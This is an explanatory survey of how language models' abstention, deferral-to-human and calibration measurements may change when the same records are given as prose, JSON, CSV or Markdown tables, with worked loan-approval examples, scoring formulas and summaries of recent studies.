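# Testing whether abstention and calibration measurements of language models hold when the input format changes

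## Deferral, calibration and input format: the terms and the question

A language model is a program that reads and produces text. Organisations now use these models for routine decisions, such as approving a loan or removing a comment. Because the models make mistakes, researchers measure how often a model declines to decide, either by withholding an answer (abstention) or by passing the case to a person (deferral). They also measure calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is correct. These tests usually present each case in one textual form, although the same facts can be written in many. The measurement question is whether the results hold when the form changes. Educational testers have long studied a similar question about moving exams from paper to screen.

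Take an applicant who wants to borrow \$12,000. The record comes from a loan-approval task that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, put to eight models in prose much like this:

```
The applicant is asking for $12,000 for debt consolidation. They have
five years of employment, a debt-to-income ratio of 14.3% and a credit
score of 712.
```

A bank's software would more likely hold the record as fields in a database. Turning such a record into text is serialization, and the resulting layout is the input format. JSON pairs each field name with its value:

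```
{"loan_amount_usd": 12000, "purpose": "debt consolidation",
 "years_employed": 5, "debt_to_income_pct": 14.3, "credit_score": 712}
```

CSV puts the names on one line and the values on the next, with commas between them:

```
loan_amount_usd,purpose,years_employed,debt_to_income_pct,credit_score
12000,debt consolidation,5,14.3,712
```

A Markdown table does the same with vertical bars:

```
| loan_amount_usd | purpose | years_employed | debt_to_income_pct | credit_score |
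|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12000 | debt consolidation | 5 | 14.3 | 712 |
```

All four versions give the same five facts. Keeping them equivalent takes some care even here, because a careless conversion would have lost the percent and dollar signs, which have moved into the field names.

A model should defer when it is likely to be wrong, and that can depend on the input format. If it defers on the prose version, there is a reason for it to defer on the other three as well, since the applicant, the cost of a wrong loan and the cost of a loan officer's time are all the same. But the model may be worse at reading a CSV row than a sentence. If so, it should defer more often on CSV, and deferring equally often on both would fail to account for its higher error rate on CSV. A difference between formats therefore has to be explained before anyone can call it a fault.

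### Abstention, deferral and refusal

Researchers define abstention differently. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) apply the word to any response that refrains from directly answering the question, including "I don't know", a statement of uncertainty, or an answer to only part of what the user asked. In one of their examples, a dog owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram but does not state the dog's weight. They distinguish abstention from refusal on grounds of policy, safety or copyright. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, uses a broader definition, under which a system should abstain if the question has no answer, if the model's confidence is too low, or if the question or the response conflicts with human values. The last condition includes safety refusals.

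The narrower usage is more helpful for a loan decision. A model abstains if it cannot judge because the credit score is missing. It defers if it sends the file to a loan officer. It refuses if it declines on the principle that software should not decide on anyone's credit, and it would still refuse if the file were complete. A count of "non-answers" would combine all three. This problem occurs in practice. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had to leave GPT-5-mini out of a film-recommendation task because of content filters, and its non-answers there would have given no information about its uncertainty.

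Counts of abstentions can be wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, label each response, and its labels were right on 88% of a sample that people had annotated. The choice of counting rule can matter far more than these labeling errors. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), one model's abstention rate was 20% when a grader coded its replies and 1% when a rule that looked for declared abstentions coded the same replies. A model may well express uncertainty in different words after JSON input than after prose, and the counting rule alone could then make format appear to affect abstention.

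Deferral differs from abstention because someone else receives the case and must settle it. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) calls this a routing decision. In the older approach, rejection learning, a model incurs a fixed penalty each time it passes on a case, so only its own chance of error matters. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, propose learning to defer, which replaces the fixed penalty with the error of the person who takes over. In their example, a model is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment, but the doctor it works with is even poorer at it, so the model should decide the case itself, however unsure it is.

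DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju work with the simpler problem. They charge a fixed labour cost for each deferral and treat the human's decision as correct. Under those assumptions, the model defers when its probability of being correct falls below a single number, the deferral threshold. The assumptions also limit what a deferral rate can show because, as *READY or Not* (2026) observes, the rate doesn't measure what happens to the deferred cases.

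### Confidence and its scores

To apply a threshold a model needs some estimate of its chance of being right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, list several places where researchers look for one. Verbalized confidence is what the model states when asked, for example "I am 80% sure". Token confidence comes from the model's internals. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, given the input $x$, is the product

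$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\cdot P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

Longer answers get smaller products, so researchers often take the $T$-th root. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give a product of 0.65 and a length-adjusted confidence of 0.87. Every factor depends on the input $x$, which includes the layout of the record, so the JSON and prose versions of the same record can get different values.

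A model's token confidence and verbalized confidence can disagree, and either can be good while the other is poor. Hedging and refusing to answer also convey confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that users see only the generated text, not the probabilities behind it.

Researchers can compute the usual scores from just the confidence and whether each answer was right, whichever signal they pick. Suppose a model judges ten applications. It assigns a confidence of 0.9 to five of them and judges four of those correctly. It assigns 0.6 to the other five and judges three correctly. Its accuracy is 70%.

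Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the $N$ answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

In the example, the gap is 0.1 in the upper bin and zero in the lower, so ECE is 0.05. This value depends on how the researcher draws the bins; ten bins of equal width is a common default. ECE also treats the score as the probability that the answer is correct, but *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that a token score is not necessarily such a probability.

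The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2.$$

A wrong answer at 0.9 confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, and a right one adds 0.01. The score for the ten applications is 0.205, and lower is better.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win. The example has seven right answers and three wrong ones, which make 21 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 8 pairs and ties in 10, so AUROC is 13/21, or 0.62. Deciding each bet by coin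 flip would give 0.5.

These scores can diverge. The table adds two variants of the same model, with the same right and wrong answers but different confidences, and shows how many cases each would defer at a threshold of 0.75.

| Confidence on the ten applications | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five, 0.6 on five | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 | 5 |
| 0.7 on all ten | 0.00 | 0.210 | 0.50 | 10 |
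| 0.7 on five, 0.4 on five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.62 | 10 |

A constant confidence of 0.7 gives a perfect ECE but does not help a reviewer find the errors, a weakness that *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also describes. Lowering every confidence by 0.2 does not change AUROC, but it triples ECE and doubles the number of deferrals. If a change from prose to JSON had that effect, a researcher who reported only AUROC would miss it.

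The risk-coverage curve shows what deferral buys. If a model answers $C$ questions correctly and $E$ wrongly out of $N$, and passes on the rest, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{C+E}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E}{C+E}.$$

A model that always abstains has zero coverage and an undefined risk. Moving the threshold traces out the curve. In the first row of the table, accepting every answer gives 100% coverage and 30% risk, while accepting only the answers at 0.9 gives 50% coverage and 20% risk. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) provides a real example with 1,218 test prompts. The model's error rate was 7.3% over all prompts, 2.6% over the most confident 80%, and zero over the most confident 35%. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) summarizes the curve by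 the area under it, which it calculates by averaging the selective risk over every step from the single most confident answer to the full set.

### Paper and screen

Equal scores on a reading test mean equal ability only if the medium does not affect the scores. If some questions are harder on a screen than on paper, a pupil who takes the test on a screen will score lower than an equally good reader who takes it on paper, and a teacher comparing the marks would wrongly conclude that the first pupil reads less well. If two pupils get the same score, the teacher would wrongly conclude that they read equally well, when the one who used the screen is the better reader.

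Psychometricians call the property that the teacher needs measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the standard definition: among people with the same level $\xi$ of the trait, the distribution of responses $X$ must not depend on the group $g$,

$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi).$$

In the paper-and-screen case $g$ is the medium; in the loan case it is the input format. The definition allows people of different ability to score differently and rules out only differences that remain once ability is equal. (Psychometricians also use weaker forms of it.)

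Studies differ on whether a test's medium matters. The OECD, which runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, randomly assigned students to paper or computer versions of the same questions in its 2015 field trial. Most questions worked alike in both versions, but some were harder or easier on the computer, and the scoring now allows for that. *Remote Testing of Reading Comprehension in 8-Year-Old Children* (Gnambs and Lenhard, 2023) compared 1,590 children who read on paper, on school computers, or on tablets and laptops at home. Some questions worked notably differently between conditions, but the bias in total scores was largely negligible.

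In *Paper- vs. computer-based assessment in high-stakes testing*, Atalay Kabasakal and Gündüz (2026) studied people who had taken a Turkish state exam in English both on paper and on computer. They could not isolate the effect of the medium because the two versions had different questions and took place weeks apart. Isolating the effect of format is easier with language models, because a researcher can give the same model the same record in all four formats, each in a fresh conversation, so that nothing carries over from one to the next.

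### Three claims that a format change can break

"The measurement holds across formats" can mean that the model makes the same decision on every item, where an item is one record and the question about it. A flip is a decision that differs between two formats. Some flips have nothing to do with format, because many models generate text partly at random and can decide differently when run twice on the same input. The noise floor is the rate at which decisions differ between repeated runs in one format. A researcher has to subtract it from the flip rate before attributing the remaining flips to format.

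It can also mean that the overall deferral rate stays the same. This is a weaker claim, because the rate can stay the same even when individual decisions change. Suppose a model defers on 20 of 100 applications in prose and on 20 in JSON, but only 12 applications are on both lists. The rates are identical, but 16 applications were deferred in one format and not the other. Gnambs and Lenhard's reading test shows a similar pattern, with differences on single questions that largely disappeared in the total.

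Saying that a measurement holds across formats can also mean that confidence keeps its relation to correctness, so that 0.8 stands for the same chance of being right in every format. Calibration can change even when every decision stays the same. For example, if a model defers below a threshold of 0.75 and a new format lowers all confidences above that threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 without changing accuracy, the model still defers on the same cases. Decisions can also change while calibration holds, as when a model reads CSV badly, lowers its confidence by the right amount and so defers more often. Good confidence estimates do not guarantee good deferral either. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that when the penalty for wrong answers rose, the quality of the models' stated confidence held steady, but the models failed to use it to abstain.

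Which claim matters depends on the user. Consider a lender that handles 10,000 applications a month. It picks a model with a published deferral rate of 20% and hires enough loan officers for 2,000 reviews. The published test used prose, but the lender's software sends JSON. If the deferral rate on JSON is 35%, the officers face 3,500 reviews. If it is 5%, they get 500, and the model decides 1,500 more applications by itself than the lender planned. If the rate stays at 20% but the model defers different applications, the staffing is right, but whether a given applicant gets a human review depends partly on the input format. And if the same confidence score corresponds to a different error rate on JSON, a cut-off tuned on prose no longer gives the error rate the lender intended.

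The same problem affects the choice of model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated that Qwen3.5-9B goes from mostly deferring to mostly acting at an accuracy of about 56%, and GPT-5-nano at about 91%, so a cautious lender would prefer GPT-5-nano. Both figures come from records written as sentences, and they would support that choice for JSON records only if GPT-5-nano still switched at a higher accuracy than Qwen3.5-9B in that format. For calibration, the lender may not have a figure for even one format. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

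## How a model's willingness to defer is turned into a number

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju obtained the thresholds of 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 91% for GPT-5-nano by telling each model how predictable a case was and counting how often it deferred. They drew the cases from records of human decisions: hotel guests kept or cancelled a booking, a lender approved or rejected an application, readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic or not, and viewers rated one film above another. The model predicts which outcome occurred, and the human's choice counts as the right answer. A loan prediction is therefore correct if it matches the lender's decision, whether or not the borrower would have repaid.

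### The two-turn test

Each test is a two-turn conversation. In the first turn, the model is given a prose description of the case and a sentence about how well a simple rule predicts cases of that kind. For a loan, the sentence might state that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The rule comes from a decision tree, a program that sorts past cases by features such as credit score. The model gives one sentence of reasoning and a prediction, coded 1 or 0. In the second turn, it is shown its prediction again and either acts on it, coded 0, or passes the case to a human, coded 1.

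A model that defers on half of all loans might require a high chance of success before acting, or it might have a low estimate of its own skill with loans. The accuracy sentence separates these explanations by giving every model the same accuracy figure for the same case. That figure matches the model's own accuracy only if the model follows the rule. For example, a model that predicts rejection for an applicant in the 91% group will be right about 9% of the time.

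Each group of cases that the tree defines is one condition with its own accuracy. Each of the eight models judged 250 cases per condition, so a deferral rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and chance alone can produce differences of several points between two conditions.

### When deferring is the cheaper choice

To say whether a model defers too much, one needs a best threshold to compare it with. Let $p$ be the chance that the model's prediction is right, $c_w$ the cost of a wrong decision and $c_\ell$ the cost of a human review. Acting costs nothing if the prediction is right and $c_w$ if it is wrong, which comes to $(1-p)\,c_w$ on average. Deferring always costs $c_\ell$. Deferring is therefore cheaper when

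$$c_\ell < (1-p)\,c_w \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w} = \tau^*.$$

If a wrong loan decision costs as much as four reviews, the model should defer whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. If an error costs as much as ten reviews, the threshold is 90%. If it costs less than two reviews, the threshold is below 50%, so a calibrated model that picks the more likely of two outcomes should never defer.

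Suppose the model's estimate of $p$ is off by a constant $\mu$, so that $\hat{p} = p + \mu$. A model that compares $\hat{p}$ with $\tau^*$ defers when $p + \mu < \tau^*$, so its effective threshold for $p$ is $\tau^* - \mu$. If it overestimates $p$ by 10 points, it acts on every case where $p$ is above 65% instead of 75%. For a case at 70%, the expected loss from acting is 1.2 reviews, compared with 1 for deferring.

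A model whose confidence is 10 points too low has an effective threshold of 85%. On a case at 80%, acting would cost 0.8 of a review and deferring costs 1, so deferring wastes 0.2. For any case between 75% and 85%, the waste is $1 - 4(1-p) = 4(p - 0.75)$ reviews, which is 0.04 at 76% and 0.36 at 84%. If 1,500 of the lender's 10,000 monthly applications are spread evenly across that band, the loan officers get 1,500 extra files. Reviewing them prevents about 300 errors, worth 1,200 reviews, which leaves a net loss of about 300 reviews. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. Their proof also shows that the loss depends on how many cases lie between the correct threshold and the shifted one, and is zero if there are none.

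*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* credits this rule to Chow in 1970, and it reappears under other scoring schemes. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points, so a model should answer when its confidence is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. This is the same formula, because abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores $1+\lambda$ less. A penalty of 3 again gives a threshold of 75%. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) also derives this version and warns that it is optimal only for honest probabilities.

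Reviewers make mistakes, and some errors do more harm than others. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) considers a small model that hands over to a larger one that is right with probability $q$. If the small model has finished its answer, the threshold becomes $q - c_\ell/c_w$. When an error is four times as bad as a review, the threshold is 75% for a reviewer who is always right and 65% for one who is right 90% of the time. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes a program that predicts whether a river will be dangerously warm for salmon. The paper treats a missed warm day as 100 times as bad as a review and a false alarm as 3 times as bad. The program should then defer a "safe" prediction once the risk of error passes 1%, but a "warm" prediction only once it passes 33%. A lender would probably need two thresholds as well,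 since approving a bad loan and turning away a good customer cost different amounts.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, estimated the cost of a review in content moderation from reviewers' pay, and the cost of an error from the customers a company would lose. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, for which the simple rule gives a threshold of 36%. The researchers instead searched held-out data for the cheapest threshold and found it near 50%. Their cost formula adds the cost of an error that gets through and subtracts the cost of one that a reviewer catches, which counts each error twice. With perfectly calibrated scores, this formula would put the best threshold at 68%. Thresholds from different studies therefore can't be compared unless their cost formulas match.

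### From deferral rates to a threshold

In the main runs, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did not tell the models any costs. They plotted each model's deferral rate against accuracy for all conditions in the four datasets and fitted a straight line. They call the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% deferral the implicit threshold. The right-hand column below gives the error cost for which that threshold would be best.

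| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

GPT-5-mini behaves as if a wrong decision cost about two reviews, and GPT-5-nano as if it cost eleven. The gap between these two models from one developer is 38 points, and the smaller one is the more cautious. In the Qwen family the gap is 25 points and the larger model is the more cautious, so size does not predict the threshold. (The study's introduction links a low threshold with a preference for escalating, but by its own formula a low threshold means acting more often.)

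Successive releases can differ too. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gives a model one score for how well it separates tasks it should do from tasks it should decline, and another for its general tendency to act. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the separation score rose from 1.37 to 1.78 and the score for tendency to act rose from 0.13 to 0.47.

To measure a model's self-estimated accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the sentence stating the accuracy and ran the cases again. They then used the model's earlier curve to find the stated accuracy that matched the new deferral rate. Suppose a model defers on 60% of cases when the stated accuracy is 70%, and on 40% when it is 80%. If it defers on 40% without the sentence, its self-estimated accuracy is 80%. If it is actually right on 72% of those cases, it is overconfident by 8 points.

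By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80%, close to its accuracy of 78%, but was 38 points too low on one loan condition and 27 points too high on one set of comments. Overconfident models can also be cautious. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest average self-estimate and one of the two highest thresholds.

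This method assumes that removing the sentence changes the model's estimate but not its threshold. That is doubtful, because the sentence also helps the model predict. In an additional test on moral dilemmas, Mixtral's predictions were right 65% of the time with the sentence and 40% without it. A model might also defer more often just because the prompt contains less information.

### How much the fitted line can bear

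A crossing point doesn't show how steeply the line falls, and the slope affects how much we can trust the crossing point. The next table uses three invented models, each tested at only two accuracy levels. The last column shows how the threshold changes if the deferral rate at 90% accuracy is four points higher, which is not much larger than the sampling error.

| Deferral rate at 60% accuracy | Deferral rate at 90% accuracy | Threshold | Threshold after a 4-point rise |
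|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 75% | 76% |
| 55% | 45% | 75% | 85% |
| 90% | 70% | 120% | 135% |

The top two models have the same threshold, but one uses the accuracy figure and the other nearly ignores it. For the model with the flat line, four points of noise look like a 10-point change in caution. If that noise appeared when the records changed from prose to JSON, a researcher could report a large format effect that wasn't there. The real fits use dozens of conditions per model, which makes the line more stable, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju note that several of the curves go up as well as down.

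The threshold of 120% in the bottom row means only that the line stays above 50% all the way to perfect accuracy. A logistic curve, which keeps every rate between 0 and 100%, would still put that row's threshold at about 109%. It is safer to report such a value as a bound, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does in a test of whether 44 open models recommend using a tool, such as a humidifier in a dry room. Of the 21 models with a well-determined crossing point, nine said yes to fewer than half of the questions at every level of evidence, so their crossing points were extrapolated from the fitted curve. The paper therefore relies only on the sign and rank order of these values.

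They also found that a preference for one answer word can look like caution. When they reversed the question and asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, the results showed that most of the apparent reluctance in four of 16 models came from a preference for the word "No". In the escalation test, 1 always means defer, so a model that tends to write 1 would seem to have a high threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju do not report a run with the codes swapped.

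Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, avoid some of these problems by reporting the slope along with the crossing point. They first measured GPT-4o's token confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. The crossing point, where GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain, was at about 77% confidence. The change was gradual. With the slope they report, the model would still abstain on roughly a quarter of questions at 97% confidence, so a single threshold describes it poorly. Their method also needs no accuracy sentence, because it plots abstention against the model's own confidence.

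### Costs, reasoning and training

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tried to move two models to a chosen threshold. They told the models in the prompt that a wrong answer carries four times the penalty of escalating, which makes 75% the best threshold. They also let the models reason at length before answering. The table gives the share of cases where each model took the action with the lower penalty.

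| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, neither change did much alone. With reasoning, the model predicted more accurately but also deferred less, and the two effects cancelled out. GPT-5-mini improved with either change alone, perhaps because its lowest setting still includes some reasoning.

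Other experiments found weaker responses to stated penalties. In *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-5 mini answered trivia questions for 1 point if right, minus 1 if wrong and 0.4 for abstaining. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer to 100 points should raise the confidence needed to justify answering from 70% to over 99%, but the share of its answers that were wrong barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* gave small open models both the probability that an answer was correct and the threshold to apply. They averaged 0.037 on a scale from 0 for ignoring the threshold to 1 for following it exactly. These tests offered points for abstaining and no human to take over the case, which may partly explain the weaker responses.

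The set-up can matter more than the model's supposed threshold. GPT-5-nano's implicit threshold of 91% is the best one for a penalty of 10 in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, so the model should have done well at that penalty if it carried the threshold from task to task. But at penalties of 10 and above, its choices on very hard exam questions matched the best policy for its own stated confidence only 19% of the time, and models in that study almost never abstained. This result is hard to reconcile with DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's description of escalation behaviour as a property of the model.

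DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got the best results by training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that take the accuracy from the sentence that states it, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of one review. The trained model chose the cheaper action in at least 98% of cases on every dataset, including the film ratings, which they had left out of training. When they removed the accuracy sentence, that share fell to about 84% on the two datasets they checked. The model made up an incorrect accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, then did the arithmetic correctly with it. When an error cost as much as four reviews, it chose the cheaper action in only 48% to 68% of cases. The training had covered four ways of wording the costs and six cost ratios, but only one way of writing the records.

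### Three routes from format to deferral

All of these results come from inputs written as prose, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju report no test of any other layout. They give one example for each dataset, such as a paragraph about "Person 1" for a hotel booking. The Wikipedia comments were already text, but the bookings, loans and film ratings came from tables, and each kind of record got one prose template.

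A different layout could change a model's deferral rate in three ways, by changing the model's accuracy, its estimate of its own accuracy, or its threshold for deferring. The table shows these for one loan application, where an error counts as much as four reviews.

| Effect of the new format | Accuracy | Self-estimate | Threshold | Action | Cost | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
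| None | 80% | 80% | 75% | acts | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy falls and the estimate follows | 70% | 70% | 75% | defers | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy falls but the estimate doesn't | 70% | 80% | 75% | acts | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Only the estimate falls | 80% | 70% | 75% | defers | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Only the threshold rises | 80% | 80% | 85% | defers | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Three of the new formats turn an action into a deferral. In one, accuracy has also fallen, so the deferral is right. In the other two, it wastes 0.2 of a review. Another format does as much harm without changing the action, so a deferral rate would not show it. The remedies also differ. A lender could avoid a layout that the model reads badly, recalibrate a biased estimate, or correct a threshold by stating the costs more clearly.

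Accuracy is the easiest of the three to check, since a researcher can mark the model's first-turn predictions in each format. The self-estimate and the threshold are harder to separate. The model decides by comparing them, so a self-estimate that is 10 points too low leads to the same decisions as a threshold that is 10 points too high. To tell them apart, researchers need a way to measure or change the estimate that doesn't rely on those decisions. Kumaran and colleagues did this by directly altering the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they pushed it toward low confidence and 7.0% when they pushed it toward high confidence. About 67% of the effect came through changed confidence and 26% through a changed rule for turning confidence into abstention, so a single intervention can affect both.

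In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option. They used English text to set a confidence cut-off meant to keep accuracy at 95% among the cases the model decides. The cut-off met that target in 8 of 51 other language settings. Translation changes the input far more than layout does, so this result doesn't predict the size of a format effect. Missing the target also doesn't, by itself, show whether accuracy or confidence changed.

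Researchers who can't access a model's internals can still use the accuracy sentence to test its deferral. They could keep the sentence's wording the same while changing the record from prose to JSON, CSV or a table, and fit a separate deferral curve for each format. However, because the sentence is itself prose, a model may give it more weight after a block of JSON, where it is the only plain English about the case, than at the end of a paragraph. That difference would look like a change in the model's threshold.

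## The same facts in different formats, and what they do to decisions

A new format can change how often a model is right, and therefore how often it should defer. Many experiments have measured how format affects accuracy, and a few have measured how it affects individual decisions. None of those below let the model pass a case to a human. The results range from no visible change to a fall of 56 percentage points in accuracy, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers held constant.

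### When two versions contain the same facts

Two versions of a record are equivalent if a program can turn each back into the same record without guessing and the instruction to the model is the same. This test is stricter than asking whether a reader would call them the same. The table shows how an ordinary conversion of the loan record can fail it.

| What must match | How a conversion can break it |
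|---|---|
| Field names | The CSV header has `dti` and the prose has "debt-to-income ratio" |
| Field order | A JSON library sorts the fields alphabetically, so the credit score comes first |
| Units | The percent sign disappears, and 14.3 could be a percentage or a ratio |
| Precision | A spreadsheet rounds 14.3 to 14 |
| Missing values | JSON has `null`, CSV has nothing between two commas, and the prose omits the subject |
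| Instruction | One prompt asks for a decision and the other for a risk label |

Missing values matter most for abstention. Suppose the bank has no credit score for the applicant. A `null` in the JSON indicates that the bank normally keeps credit scores but lacks this one. A paragraph that never mentions credit scores leaves out both facts, so a model that abstains on the JSON but decides on the paragraph may be responding to a real difference in information. Writing "not recorded" in all four versions removes the difference.

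Field names also carry information. Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, had five models classify rows from 24 public datasets, with either placeholders or the real column names. For four of the models, the real names raised AUROC by 0.06 to 0.08. (AUROC here compares rows from the positive and negative classes, not right and wrong answers.)

Natural prose is the hardest format to match. A program can't recover the field name `years_employed` from "Five years of employment". A rigid template such as "The years_employed is 5" passes the test, but people don't write like that. Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of prose in *Accept or Deny?*, a study of loan approval. Their rigid version reads "The age is 32. The sex is female." Their natural version, which they call LIFT, begins "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan". It includes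 the unit "years", which their JSON lacks. They also corrected misspelled column names for LIFT, such as "xperience" and "educatn" in the Ghanaian data, so a better result with LIFT could come from the corrected spelling.

Some tables don't fit every format. Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, list six structural features of tables and check which formats can express them. CSV and standard Markdown can both hold a plain grid, but neither can merge cells, nest one header under another or stack several sections in one table. A loan file with two borrowers and three existing debts would pose a similar problem. JSON can nest the debts under each borrower, but a single CSV row needs new field names such as `borrower2_debt3`. A flat record like the one above avoids this problem, so it suits a format experiment.

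### What equivalent versions still do not share

Even a perfect conversion changes the text the model reads. JSON repeats each field name in every record, so 100 loan applications with five fields contain 500 field names in JSON and five in CSV. Markup also adds tokens. In *TeleTables* (2026), a test of how well models read telecoms tables, Markdown used 42% fewer tokens than HTML, the markup language of web pages.

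CSV is short because it writes the field names once, in a header, which separates them from the values. In a file with $n$ fields, $n-1$ other entries stand between a field's name and its value in the first row, and $rn-1$ in row $r$. For the five loan fields, that is 4 entries in the first row and 499 in the hundredth. In JSON, each name is next to its value. Formats also differ in how often they appear in a model's training text and in what surrounds them there.

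All of these differences are part of the format, so an experiment should leave them in. A researcher can and should hold constant the position of the instruction, the format of the answer and the software that reads the file. For example, if the question follows the record in the prose prompt but comes before it in the CSV prompt, any change in decisions could come from the order rather than the format.

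The answer format is easy to overlook because software that sends JSON usually needs JSON back. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) gave 44 models 31 requests with many acceptable answers, such as naming a tree, and then repeated them with an instruction to reply in JSON. When the request was to pick a word, the share of replies giving the most common answer, "serendipity", rose from 41% to 64%. When asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean in ordinary chat but named it every time in JSON. Asking for XML narrowed the answers about as much as asking for JSON, while asking for CSV had no significant effect across the full set of requests.

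These requests had no wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show any loss of accuracy. But a borderline loan application also has more than one defensible answer. If a test uses prose for both input and output, and the bank uses JSON for both, a difference in decisions could come from the input format or the output format.

### Uploading the same case as four kinds of file

File-reading software affects the study with the largest reported effects. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, tested document services from four companies: OpenAI (running GPT-4o, in its August 2024 version), Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and Alibaba (Qwen-Long). They drew 250 cases from each of four datasets:

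- MedQA has multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams.
- Construct has patient records that the researchers assembled from public data.
- DiscrimEval has decisions about people, designed to reveal discrimination.
- Credit Card has clients of a Taiwanese bank who may or may not default.

They uploaded each case as a plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV file, three times per format, for 48,000 runs in total. To keep the versions equivalent, they generated all four files from one intermediate record, kept the instruction outside the file, and laid out each format as a real user would. Two experts checked 20 sets of files and found no differences in meaning. This result is still compatible with faults in up to about 14% of all the sets.

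For each case and run, they compared the four decisions and counted a disagreement if any two differed. The table gives the percentage of comparisons with a disagreement.

| Dataset | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 65.86 | 76.44 | 17.40 | 41.96 |
| Construct | 29.47 | 44.53 | 21.47 | 57.20 |
| DiscrimEval | 17.07 | 8.80 | 12.27 | 21.73 |
| Credit Card | 52.93 | 25.47 | 91.60 | 77.07 |

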